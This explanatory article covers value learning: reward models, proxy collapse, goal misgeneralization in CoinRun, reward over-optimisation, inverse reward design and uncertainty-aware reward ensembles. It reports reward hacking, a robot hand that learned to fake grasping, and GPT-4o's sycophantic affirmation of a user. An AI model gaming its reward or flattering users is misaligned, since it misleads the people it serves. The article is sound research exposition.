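# How AI systems represent uncertainty about what people want, and whether several hypotheses keep a proxy from taking over

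## How does a learned value turn into a proxy?

Value learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from evidence, such as their choices, ratings or corrections, instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. The evidence is always limited, and a system can learn a proxy, which is a stand-in for what people had in mind. Proxies are also common outside computing. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, mentions test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. These measures are useful as long as they rise and fall with what people care about. A system that has learned a proxy may keep pursuing it after that stops being true.

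One proposed remedy is for the system to keep several hypotheses about what people want and narrow them down by asking. Whether this can work depends on how the system acquired the proxy, and so on how machines learn values.

### Rewards, policies and comparisons

A reward function assigns each outcome or action a number for how desirable it is. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives these numbers and adjusts its behaviour to increase their total. Its policy maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, so a policy that switches the heater on below 70°F and off above it will score well.

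A thermostat's reward function can be written in one line, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg or cleaning a table, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A simple formula based on a robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan recalled that researchers used to pretend a perfect reward function "falls from the sky", and later turned to learning the reward function from human feedback.

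Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network, the reward model, on human comparisons. A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The reward model learned to give scores that fitted these answers. Meanwhile, the policy, which chose the program's actions, was trained to score well on the current reward model, and its new behaviour supplied new clips. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical pair, and between half an hour and five hours for a whole task. Chatbot developers later used the same method, with a person comparing two answers to one prompt and the language model as the policy.

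The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that a person prefers y₂ to y₁ is

P(y₂ beats y₁) = σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings is used to predict who will win. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each recorded pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),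 which is near zero when the preferred answer scores far higher and grows as the rejected answer's score rises relative to it.

The formula also contains a human model, an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want. It assumes that people pick the better option more reliably when the difference between the options is larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) interprets this as describing a noisy or unreliable judge. Christiano and colleagues thought the model still overestimated people's reliability, because people sometimes slip even on easy pairs, so they added a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They assumed this figure rather than measuring it.

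### What proxy collapse means

Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, uses "proxy collapse" for institutions that drift from their mission under simplified metrics, such as software firms that close support tickets instead of making their software reliable. It is not a standard technical term. Applied to a learning system, it means that the system comes to pursue a proxy instead of the intended value.

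The nearest established term is reward hacking, which *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three clean rooms equally but mentions only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. The paper proves that this possibility is very hard to rule out. Over all possible policies, including randomised ones, a proxy avoids it only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score.

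Reward hacking requires a faulty score. A system can also adopt a proxy even though its score was right, or because people's answers misled it from the start. Proxy collapse covers all of these cases, and it happens through premature selection, over-optimisation or confident error.

### Premature selection

Premature selection means settling on one of several accounts of the goal that fit the training data equally well. The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else was rewarded. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers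 put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same behaviour in a replication. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, shows how little the coin mattered to the trained agent. The agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude program that only moved or jumped right bumped into it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead may come only from being better at avoiding lava and monsters.

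The reward function was correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues connect this to underspecification, where several different models fit the training data equally well. They take the term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). When the data fit more than one goal, the learner's built-in biases determine which one it learns, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. The harm appeared only with a distribution shift, a change between the situations seen in training and those met later. If the coin had always stayed at the right-hand end, nobody would have noticed that the agent was pursuing a different goal. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, because those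 levels distinguished the two goals.

Another possible explanation was that the agent had learned to run to the wall. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same system had learned different proxies.

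In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training could have shown whether its makers cared about the colour or the shape.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy so hard that its score rises while the true value falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert explains that an over-optimised system does get better at what the proxy measures, but that the proxy never quite matched the true value.

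Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments cost too much for an experiment of this size, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against these proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With more optimisation, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

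For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here d measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the original. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes how much the first steps gain, and β describes how fast the proxy becomes misleading. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the gain has fallen to zero. The researchers chose this form using data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. With reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

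Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in that data, and the proxy learned to score them higher. Optimisation then produces longer and longer answers, until extra length no longer makes them better. The optimiser causes this distribution shift itself, whereas in CoinRun the experimenters caused it by moving the coin. Random error in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall, at least under the simple assumptions they examine. If the proxy equals the true reward plus noise, optimisation partly selects answers that the noise happens to favour, so the true reward rises less than the proxy does, but it still rises.

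More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and the highest gold score each proxy could deliver grew in line with the square root of log M. That 500-fold increase in data raises the square root by only about 40%.

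Using a proxy does not always end in a loss, although Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable wherever the reward is itself a learned model. In Neth's example, a planner has a limited budget to spend on two goods, happiness and beauty, but can measure only happiness. The planner ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is a loss for someone who began with 3 units of each, but a slight gain for someone who began with 2 of each.

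### Confident error

Confident error means growing certain of a wrong hypothesis as evidence accumulates, where a hypothesis is one possible account of what people want. Suppose a carer cooks for an elderly man and wants to learn his tastes. Whenever she serves fish, he clears his plate, and by spring she is sure that he loves it. But he has disliked fish since childhood and finishes it because his parents taught him never to leave food. She has many accurate observations, but she wrongly assumes that a clean plate means he enjoyed the food, so more of these dinners would only make her surer.

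People may choose options that only appear to match what they intend. Gao and colleagues point to this as a further danger, giving the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their own experiment could not show this kind of failure because it treated the gold model's judgments as the truth. Chatbots have a version of the problem too. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it affirmed a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data that weight support too heavily relative to accuracy can reinforce such behaviour.

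### Noise and lack of knowledge

The old man's manners always pushed the evidence in the same direction. Much of the error in human answers has no consistent direction, as when people misclick, get tired, or find two options nearly equal. These errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. Aouad and colleagues simulated them with the Bradley-Terry formula, so that 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the gold model's ranking. The peak gold score still grew in much the same pattern, with a slightly looser fit.

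A single reward model's prediction does not show whether people disagree or the model lacks knowledge. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that a person will prefer one answer to another. It may have trained on hundreds of similar pairs over which people split evenly. Or its training data may have contained nothing similar, and the two scores happened to be equal. The model would learn almost nothing from one more person's judgment of the pair in the first case, but could learn a lot from it in the second.

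Training several models on the same comparisons might reveal the difference. Each should have learned to predict about 50% on the pair that divides people, but their predictions may vary on the unfamiliar pair, where training hasn't forced them to agree. Christiano and colleagues used this kind of disagreement to choose which clips to show people, although it made the results worse on some tasks.

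The same idea is the main reason to hope that several hypotheses could stop a proxy from taking over. If a CoinRun agent had kept both "get the coin" and "go right" as possible goals, the two would have implied the same run on every training level. On the first level with the coin somewhere else, they would conflict before the agent took a step, while it could still stop or ask.

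## In what forms can a system hold several hypotheses about what people want?

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a general way for an agent to keep several possible goals at once. A utility function, in this setting, assigns a number to everything an agent might do and see. Dewey's agent receives a pool of utility functions instead of one. A probability distribution P gives each function a weight, and the weights change with the agent's experience. The agent values a possible history h of actions and observations at

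V(h) = Σ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the sum runs over every utility function U in the pool. Suppose the pool contains two functions, and a history in which the agent fetches the coin is worth 10 according to one and 0 according to the other. If the events in that history give the two functions probabilities of 70% and 30%, the history is worth 7.

The agent learns only through P. The formula doesn't specify which observations count as evidence for one utility function over another, or how strongly, so someone has to decide. LessWrong's encyclopedia article *Value learning* compares Dewey's agent to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and couldn't run on any real computer. A working system needs a smaller pool of hypotheses and a definite rule for P.

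### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Ramachandran and Amir had published such a rule in 2007, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers someone's reward function from their behaviour. Usually many reward functions fit, so Ramachandran and Amir give every reward function a probability. In one of their examples, an expert takes an action that leads to one of three places at random, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The action would make sense whichever of these places the expert values. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of ambiguity can remain however many demonstrations the learner sees.

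The calculation starts from a prior, the probabilities the learner gives to reward functions before it has any evidence. Ramachandran and Amir recommend a prior that favours rewards near zero if most situations probably don't matter, and one that favours very high and very low rewards if the task has a few clear goals.

The calculation also needs a human model. Theirs assumes that the expert is trying to collect as much reward as possible, is not experimenting, and chooses better actions more often:

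P(a | s, R) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(a′)).

This is the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s if the true reward function is R. Q(a) is the total future reward, as measured by R, from taking action a and then acting as well as possible. The sum runs over all available actions a′. As *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains, actions with more long-term reward are exponentially more likely. Each extra point of reward multiplies an action's odds by e^β. Researchers call this assumption Boltzmann rationality. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model. β measures how reliable the expert is. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at very high values the expert almost always picks the best action.

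Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the human model into the posterior, which is the set of probabilities that the hypotheses have once the learner has taken the evidence D into account:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(D | R) is the product of the probabilities of all the choices the learner has seen.

Suppose a learner watches a person play CoinRun and starts with a probability of 50% for each of two goals, "get the coin" and "go right". On ordinary levels, both goals make running right equally likely, so the probabilities stay at 50% even after a thousand levels. Then the person meets a level with the coin on the left, and goes left. Suppose going left is worth one point more than going right if the goal is the coin, and one point less if the goal is to go right, and β is 2. This choice had a probability of 88% under "get the coin" and 12%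 under "go right", so the posterior for "get the coin" rises to 88%. A second choice of the same kind raises it to 98%. With a less reliable player, at β = 0.5, the first choice would have raised it only to 62%.

The posterior thus keeps the hypotheses that the training levels did not distinguish, while a learner that keeps only its single best guess has to choose among them arbitrarily. But the calculation depends on the human model, and a wrong model can make the learner confident of the wrong goal, as it did for the carer who served fish.

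Computing the posterior is hard. Ramachandran and Amir used a random walk that visits each reward function in proportion to its probability, but this often requires computing the best behaviour for a new reward function before taking another step. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) still described such methods as typically limited to small problems, where the reward was often a weighted sum of a few hand-chosen features. Developers did apply inverse reinforcement learning on a large scale, for example to routes in Google Maps and self-driving cars in heavy traffic, but Bajgar and colleagues note that these systems generally learned only one reward function.

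Their own method saves effort by learning a distribution over the Q-values. Getting from the Q-values to the reward takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next situation, E is the average over possible next situations, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. Computing a reward's Q-values requires solving the whole planning problem. Bajgar and colleagues approximate the posterior with bell curves. Their method is the first Bayesian one of this kind to learn from raw pixels, and they tested it on grid worlds, a lunar lander, simulated motorway driving and two Atari games.

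### Treating a written reward as evidence

A programmer who writes a reward function by hand also gives evidence about what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Alice expects only grass and dirt, and her reward function covers only those. If the robot comes to lava and takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight through, because nothing in the function penalizes lava.

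Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward function the better a robot optimising it would do, by her true standards, in the environment she had in mind. The robot can use this assumption to infer those standards from the reward function she wrote.

The reward in their model is a weighted sum. Each route has a list of features φ, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain, and the reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Alice's true weights are w\*, which the robot does not know, and the weights she wrote down are w̃. The robot first works out how it would behave in the training environment if it optimised w̃, and records the average features of that behaviour, φ̃. The true value of the behaviour is then w\*·φ̃, and the likelihood is

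P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃).

This is Boltzmann rationality again, with Alice choosing between reward functions as the expert chose between actions. The number β now stands for her skill at designing rewards. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*).

Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential for every reward function that Alice could have written. This term makes the posterior depend on how much better Alice's choice would do than the alternatives. Otherwise, a hypothesis that gives every route a high reward would seem more probable just because its rewards are large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret "some of the apples are red". A listener concludes that not all of them are red, because a speaker who meant "all" would have used that word.

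Suppose a route on the training map has eight steps on dirt, one on grass and none on lava. Its true value is 8 × w(dirt) + 1 × w(grass) + 0 × w(lava), plus the value of the target. No route on that map crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect Z either. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for lava is identical to the prior. Lava may be harmless, excellent or disastrous, and any weight Alice wrote for it is no evidence of which. Her preference for dirt over grass did affect the training routes, so the robot has learned something about that preference.

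The same reasoning applies to a proxy that matched the true goal in training. In another version of the problem, the robot has two sensors that both identify the terrain correctly on the training map. After training, the robot encounters lava, which one sensor reads as the target and the other as grass. Alice could have put her weights on either sensor without changing the robot's behaviour in training, so the posterior leaves open which sensor to trust, much as CoinRun's training levels left open whether the coin or the direction mattered.

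Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. The robot sampled reward functions from its posterior and planned cautiously with them. It reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took its given reward literally often drove into it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each square. The designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of safe terrain and forgot that lava might exist. The robot still avoided lava, because reward functions that penalised the unfamiliar numbers describing it were as probable as the one the robot had received.

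The results were much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, and the robot then had only the label, without the information that showed the square was unusual. Uncertainty about rewards does not help if an earlier part of the system has already discarded that information.

The exact posterior also requires Z, which means solving a planning problem for every reward function Alice might have written. One approximation that takes less computation treats w̃ as if the robot had observed β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training, and then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The number of demonstrations, β, is higher when Alice is assumed to be more skilled. The method still depends on the list of features. If the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue colour values,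 perhaps no weighted sum of them would come close to what Alice wants. The model of Alice is also simple. It treats her mistakes as random and leaves out any systematic blind spot.

### Approximating a posterior with neural networks

Reward models for chatbots can have billions of parameters, too many for anyone to compute an exact posterior over them. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, and Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that this score comes with no principled measure of uncertainty. Developers have several substitutes for the exact posterior, which can detect different kinds of uncertainty.

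The most common substitute is an ensemble, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods. An ensemble is several models trained for the same task, and the spread of their scores measures the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), every member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new, random final layer, and training then adjusted the entire network. For each member, every human comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all, so each member learned from a different half of the data.

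An ensemble of this kind can expose gaps in the data, but each member is a full network, so ensembles tend to be small and their spread is a rough estimate of uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. All the members also start from the same pretrained model, so they may share its mistakes.

A smaller design gives one network several heads, which are small final layers that each turn the network's internal summary of an answer into a score. According to *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024), if the main network has M parameters and each head has L, a network with k heads has M + kL parameters, compared with k(M + L) for k separate models. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), ten heads of 2,048 parameters each shared Google's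 Gemma-2B. The final stage of training adjusted only those 20,480 parameters, and the whole ensemble took up about 9.34 gigabytes, the same as a single model.

But all ten heads take the same 2,048 numbers as input. If that summary leaves out something that matters to people, no head can use it, and the heads' outputs cannot differ because of it. Simple heads trained on the same data also tend to end up alike. The training objective in *RewardUQ* counters this by penalizing each head for moving away from its random starting point, so the heads stay different unless the data pull them together.

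LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable adjustments spread through a shared network, are a middle option between separate models and separate heads. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that adapters that differed only in their random starting points gave unsatisfactory estimates of uncertainty. The researchers suspected that the adapters were too similar and added a training term to make them differ more.

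A single reward model can also output a distribution over scores. It may predict a mean and a variance, which describe a bell curve, or several quantiles, such as the scores below which 10%, 50% and 90% of the probability lies. Quantiles can also describe lopsided distributions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes a language model with one small head that predicts quantiles, which needs much less compute than an ensemble.

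The meaning of the distribution depends on the training method. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, explains that a variance learned as an output captures ambiguity in the human data. For an answer unlike anything in training, this variance is just another prediction from the same network, and it may be small even though the training data provide no basis for the score. A Bayesian reward model instead keeps a posterior over its weights, often only those in the final layer, and the posterior is wider when the data have constrained those weights less.

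The choice of method may matter less than the choice of model. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident when the plausible score ranges of two answers do not overlap, then checks how often confident predictions are right. The model's size and starting point had the largest effect on the results. Most earlier work started from general-purpose language models, and would probably have done better with models already tuned to judge answers.

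### Uncertainty about one person and disagreement among many

The weights on a set of reward functions can also represent either uncertainty about what people want or disagreement among them. Weights of 80% and 20% on two reward functions may mean that the system is 80% sure everyone wants what the first one describes. They may also mean that it is certain 80% of people want that and 20% want what the second describes, in which case neither function should be eliminated as a mistake.

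*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that annotation errors account for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Most public datasets nevertheless record one label per comparison, either because only one person judged it or because someone merged the votes. A merged label doesn't show whether the majority was 51% or 99%.

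In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show what happens when a single reward function has to fit people who disagree. They imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on users' feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

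For example, suppose 80% of users lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant, and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is then worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average. But the answer without the grant wins 80% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score it about 1.4 points higher. The model would learn the same gap if the low-income students gained 2,000 points instead of 20, or if all users were alike, mildly disliked the topic and sometimes chose at random, so nobody could tell these cases apart from the learned reward alone.

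Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences people's choices but is missing from the data, such as a person's income, the instructions an annotator received, or a passing mood. They prove that, with unlimited data, an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who would prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, but in other cases the two can differ. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, because comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

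Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives every answer a distribution of values. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When a person prefers answer a to answer b, the training penalty is

−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, so the fraction inside it becomes a probability between 0 and 1. The other version chooses a fixed row of possible values and predicts a probability for each. In both versions, the spread stands for hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues state plainly that it does not represent uncertainty from limited data, and that it would not vanish even with infinitely many comparisons.

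One test of the method used a dataset in which some annotators had judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others how harmless, and the model was not told which. The statistic r², the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explain, falls as the effect of hidden context grows. For the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict between the two standards.

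The conflict matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The distributional models did worse when judged by their averages, at 30.5% and 32.1%. They did better than the standard model only when the decision rule used the disagreement they represented. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution lowered the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was about two points below the standard model's 68.2%.

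Separate distributions for each answer also don't record who holds which opinion. If two versions of a divisive answer differ only in a spelling mistake, everyone prefers the correct one, but the formula above treats their values as independent draws. If each has a standard deviation of 5 and the correct version's mean is half a point higher, the predicted share who prefer it is only about 53%. To fit the real votes, training would have to exaggerate the difference in means or understate how much people disagree about the answer.

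### Calibrated sets of viewpoints

Whole reward functions avoid this problem, because each one ranks all the answers from a single point of view. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of them to match the way people divide. Each reward function rⱼ has a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. For two answers to the same prompt, the set predicts that the share of people who prefer y₁ to y₂ is

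p̂ = the sum of αⱼ over every rⱼ that scores y₁ above y₂.

The set is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p\*)² over prompts and pairs of answers is at most ε, where p̂ is the predicted share of people who favour one answer over the other and p\* is the true share. If three of four equally weighted reward functions favour y₁, the predicted share is 75%. If 70% of people favour y₁, the squared error for that pair is 0.0025.

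Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues prove that an approximately calibrated set can be small, because the number of reward functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε. They also prove that removing the most extreme functions, those that disagree with the population far more than necessary, reduces calibration by only a limited amount.

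In practice, the researchers build the set one model at a time. The first reward model learns to predict the share of annotators who chose each answer. Each later model learns to predict the remaining error, and the procedure adjusts all the weights after each addition. The researchers trained eight models for each of four datasets, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B. Human annotators judged the answers in three of the datasets, and other models scored those in the fourth.

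On new prompts, two to four reward models were better calibrated than the best possible single reward function, and the gains levelled off at around six. The comparison favours the ensemble, because a single reward function in this test has to predict that either everyone or no one prefers an answer, so it is far off whenever people are split. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model could, in principle, predict that 63% of people prefer an answer. The ensemble's main advantage is that its members represent separate viewpoints, so developers can train a policy on each one, then show users several answers or let them choose the policy they prefer. The members ranked answers differently on most of the datasets, and were most alike on Reddit summaries, where people also agreed most.

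These viewpoints need not belong to any actual group of people. For example, one population might split evenly between ranking three answers A, B, C and ranking them C, B, A, while another splits evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B. Every pair of answers splits 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish them, although B is nobody's favourite in the first and the favourite of half the people in the second. Halpern and colleagues therefore look for any set of viewpoints that reproduces the votes, and do not try to recover the true set. Rankings of three or more answers would supply some of the missing information.

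A system that serves one person can use disagreement among other people as a prior about what that person wants. The disagreement then becomes uncertainty about one person, which evidence can reduce. For example, before a student has typed anything, the college chatbot might assign a 20% probability that the Pell Grant matters to her, and her answer to a single question about her family's income would change that probability greatly.

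In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) write such hypotheses about individuals in plain English. A language model reads some of a person's past ratings and describes the values that seem to lie behind them. A second model uses only this description to predict the person's other ratings. On four large datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. Demographic details added little, except in a survey of American political opinions. The person can also read and correct the description, which is hardly possible with the weights of a neural network.

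The number of hypotheses such a system needs depends on the topic. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people by these profiles, two groups kept 60% of the useful information in ratings of toxic language and 51% in the political survey. Eight groups predicted about as well as a separate profile for every person on those topics, but did noticeably worse on hate speech and moral judgments.

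## How should a system act when its hypotheses disagree?

A system with several hypotheses about what people want still has to choose one action. The simplest rule is to weight each hypothesis's score by its probability and add the results, as in Dewey's formula. But an agent that does only this behaves as if it had a single reward function.

### Why averaging removes the disagreement

For any policy π, let η(s, a) measure how often π takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less. The total reward to expect from the policy under a reward function R is then

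J(π, R) = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a),

an identity on which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) build *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. If the reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected value of the policy is

Σᵢ pᵢ J(π, Rᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ Σ η(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a) = Σ η(s, a) [Σᵢ pᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)] = J(π, R̄),

where R̄ = Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ is the average reward function. The proof only changes the order of addition. This works because η depends on the policy and the world, not on which hypothesis is true, and because the probabilities stay fixed. Every policy therefore has the same value under the whole set as under R̄ alone, and the policy that is best for R̄ is best for the set.

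Suppose a CoinRun agent assigns a 50% probability to each of two possible goals, "get the coin" and "go right", with 10 points for success under either, and expects to learn nothing more about which is correct. It will behave exactly like an agent with a single reward function that gives 5 points for getting the coin and 5 for reaching the right-hand end. If the coin is on the left, the agent will take the route that scores highest and have no reason to stop or ask.

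When an agent maximises the average of its hypotheses, the individual hypotheses hardly matter. A forum post, *You know you have to maximise 0.5R1+0.5R2*, gives the example of an agent that splits its belief evenly between 1.5R₁ − 0.5R₂ and 1.5R₂ − 0.5R₁. These conflict far more sharply than R₁ and R₂ do, but their average is still 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂, so the agent acts as it would if it split its belief evenly between R₁ and R₂. It also acts like an agent that is certain R₁ and R₂ matter equally.

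In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen argues that an uncertain agent's caution depends on how much it expects to learn, which he measures as the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between its later beliefs and its present ones. He thinks many people are slightly wrong to expect an uncertain agent to be careful until it knows more, because uncertainty has no such effect on an agent that expects no future observation to change its beliefs.

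Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced the same problem with their lava-avoiding robot. They note that maximising the expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", so they made the robot cautious instead. Having several hypotheses can change what an agent does only if the agent treats disagreement between them as a reason for caution or can still learn which one is right.

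### An example with three hypotheses

Suppose a robot is clearing a study and finds a box of old papers. It assigns a 45% probability to the owner wanting more space, 45% to her wanting a tidier room, and 10% to the papers being keepsakes. Throwing the papers away (plan A) is worth 10 if she wants space or tidiness and −20 if they are keepsakes. Stacking them neatly on a shelf (plan B) is worth 5 in every case.

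Three common rules combine the scores r₁, …, rₙ that a plan receives:

Mean: μ = Σ pᵢrᵢ

Worst case: the smallest rᵢ

Variance-penalised: μ − λσ², where σ² = Σ pᵢ(rᵢ − μ)²

The number λ sets how much disagreement counts against a plan. Some researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation σ instead of the variance σ², and the table subtracts half of σ. The table also includes the option of asking the owner, with a penalty of 1, and then choosing the better plan. This option assumes that she answers truthfully and that her answer shows which hypothesis is right.

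| Option | Space (45%) | Tidiness (45%) | Keepsakes (10%) | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: throw away | 10 | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 | 2.5 |
| B: stack neatly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then choose | 9 | 9 | 4 | 8.5 | 4 | 7.75 |

If the robot can't ask, it will throw the papers away if it maximises the mean, and stack them if it follows either cautious rule. If it can ask, a robot that maximises the mean will ask, because asking has a mean of 8.5 and throwing the papers away has a mean of 7. The chance to learn therefore changes its behaviour even without a cautious rule. But a robot that looks only at the minimum will not ask, because asking could leave it with 4, while stacking the papers guarantees 5.

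The information is valuable only because it can change the plan. Asking whether the person wants space or tidiness would give the robot about 0.9 bits of information on average, while asking about keepsakes would give only about 0.47. But throwing the papers away is best for both space and tidiness, so the answer to the first question would be useless.

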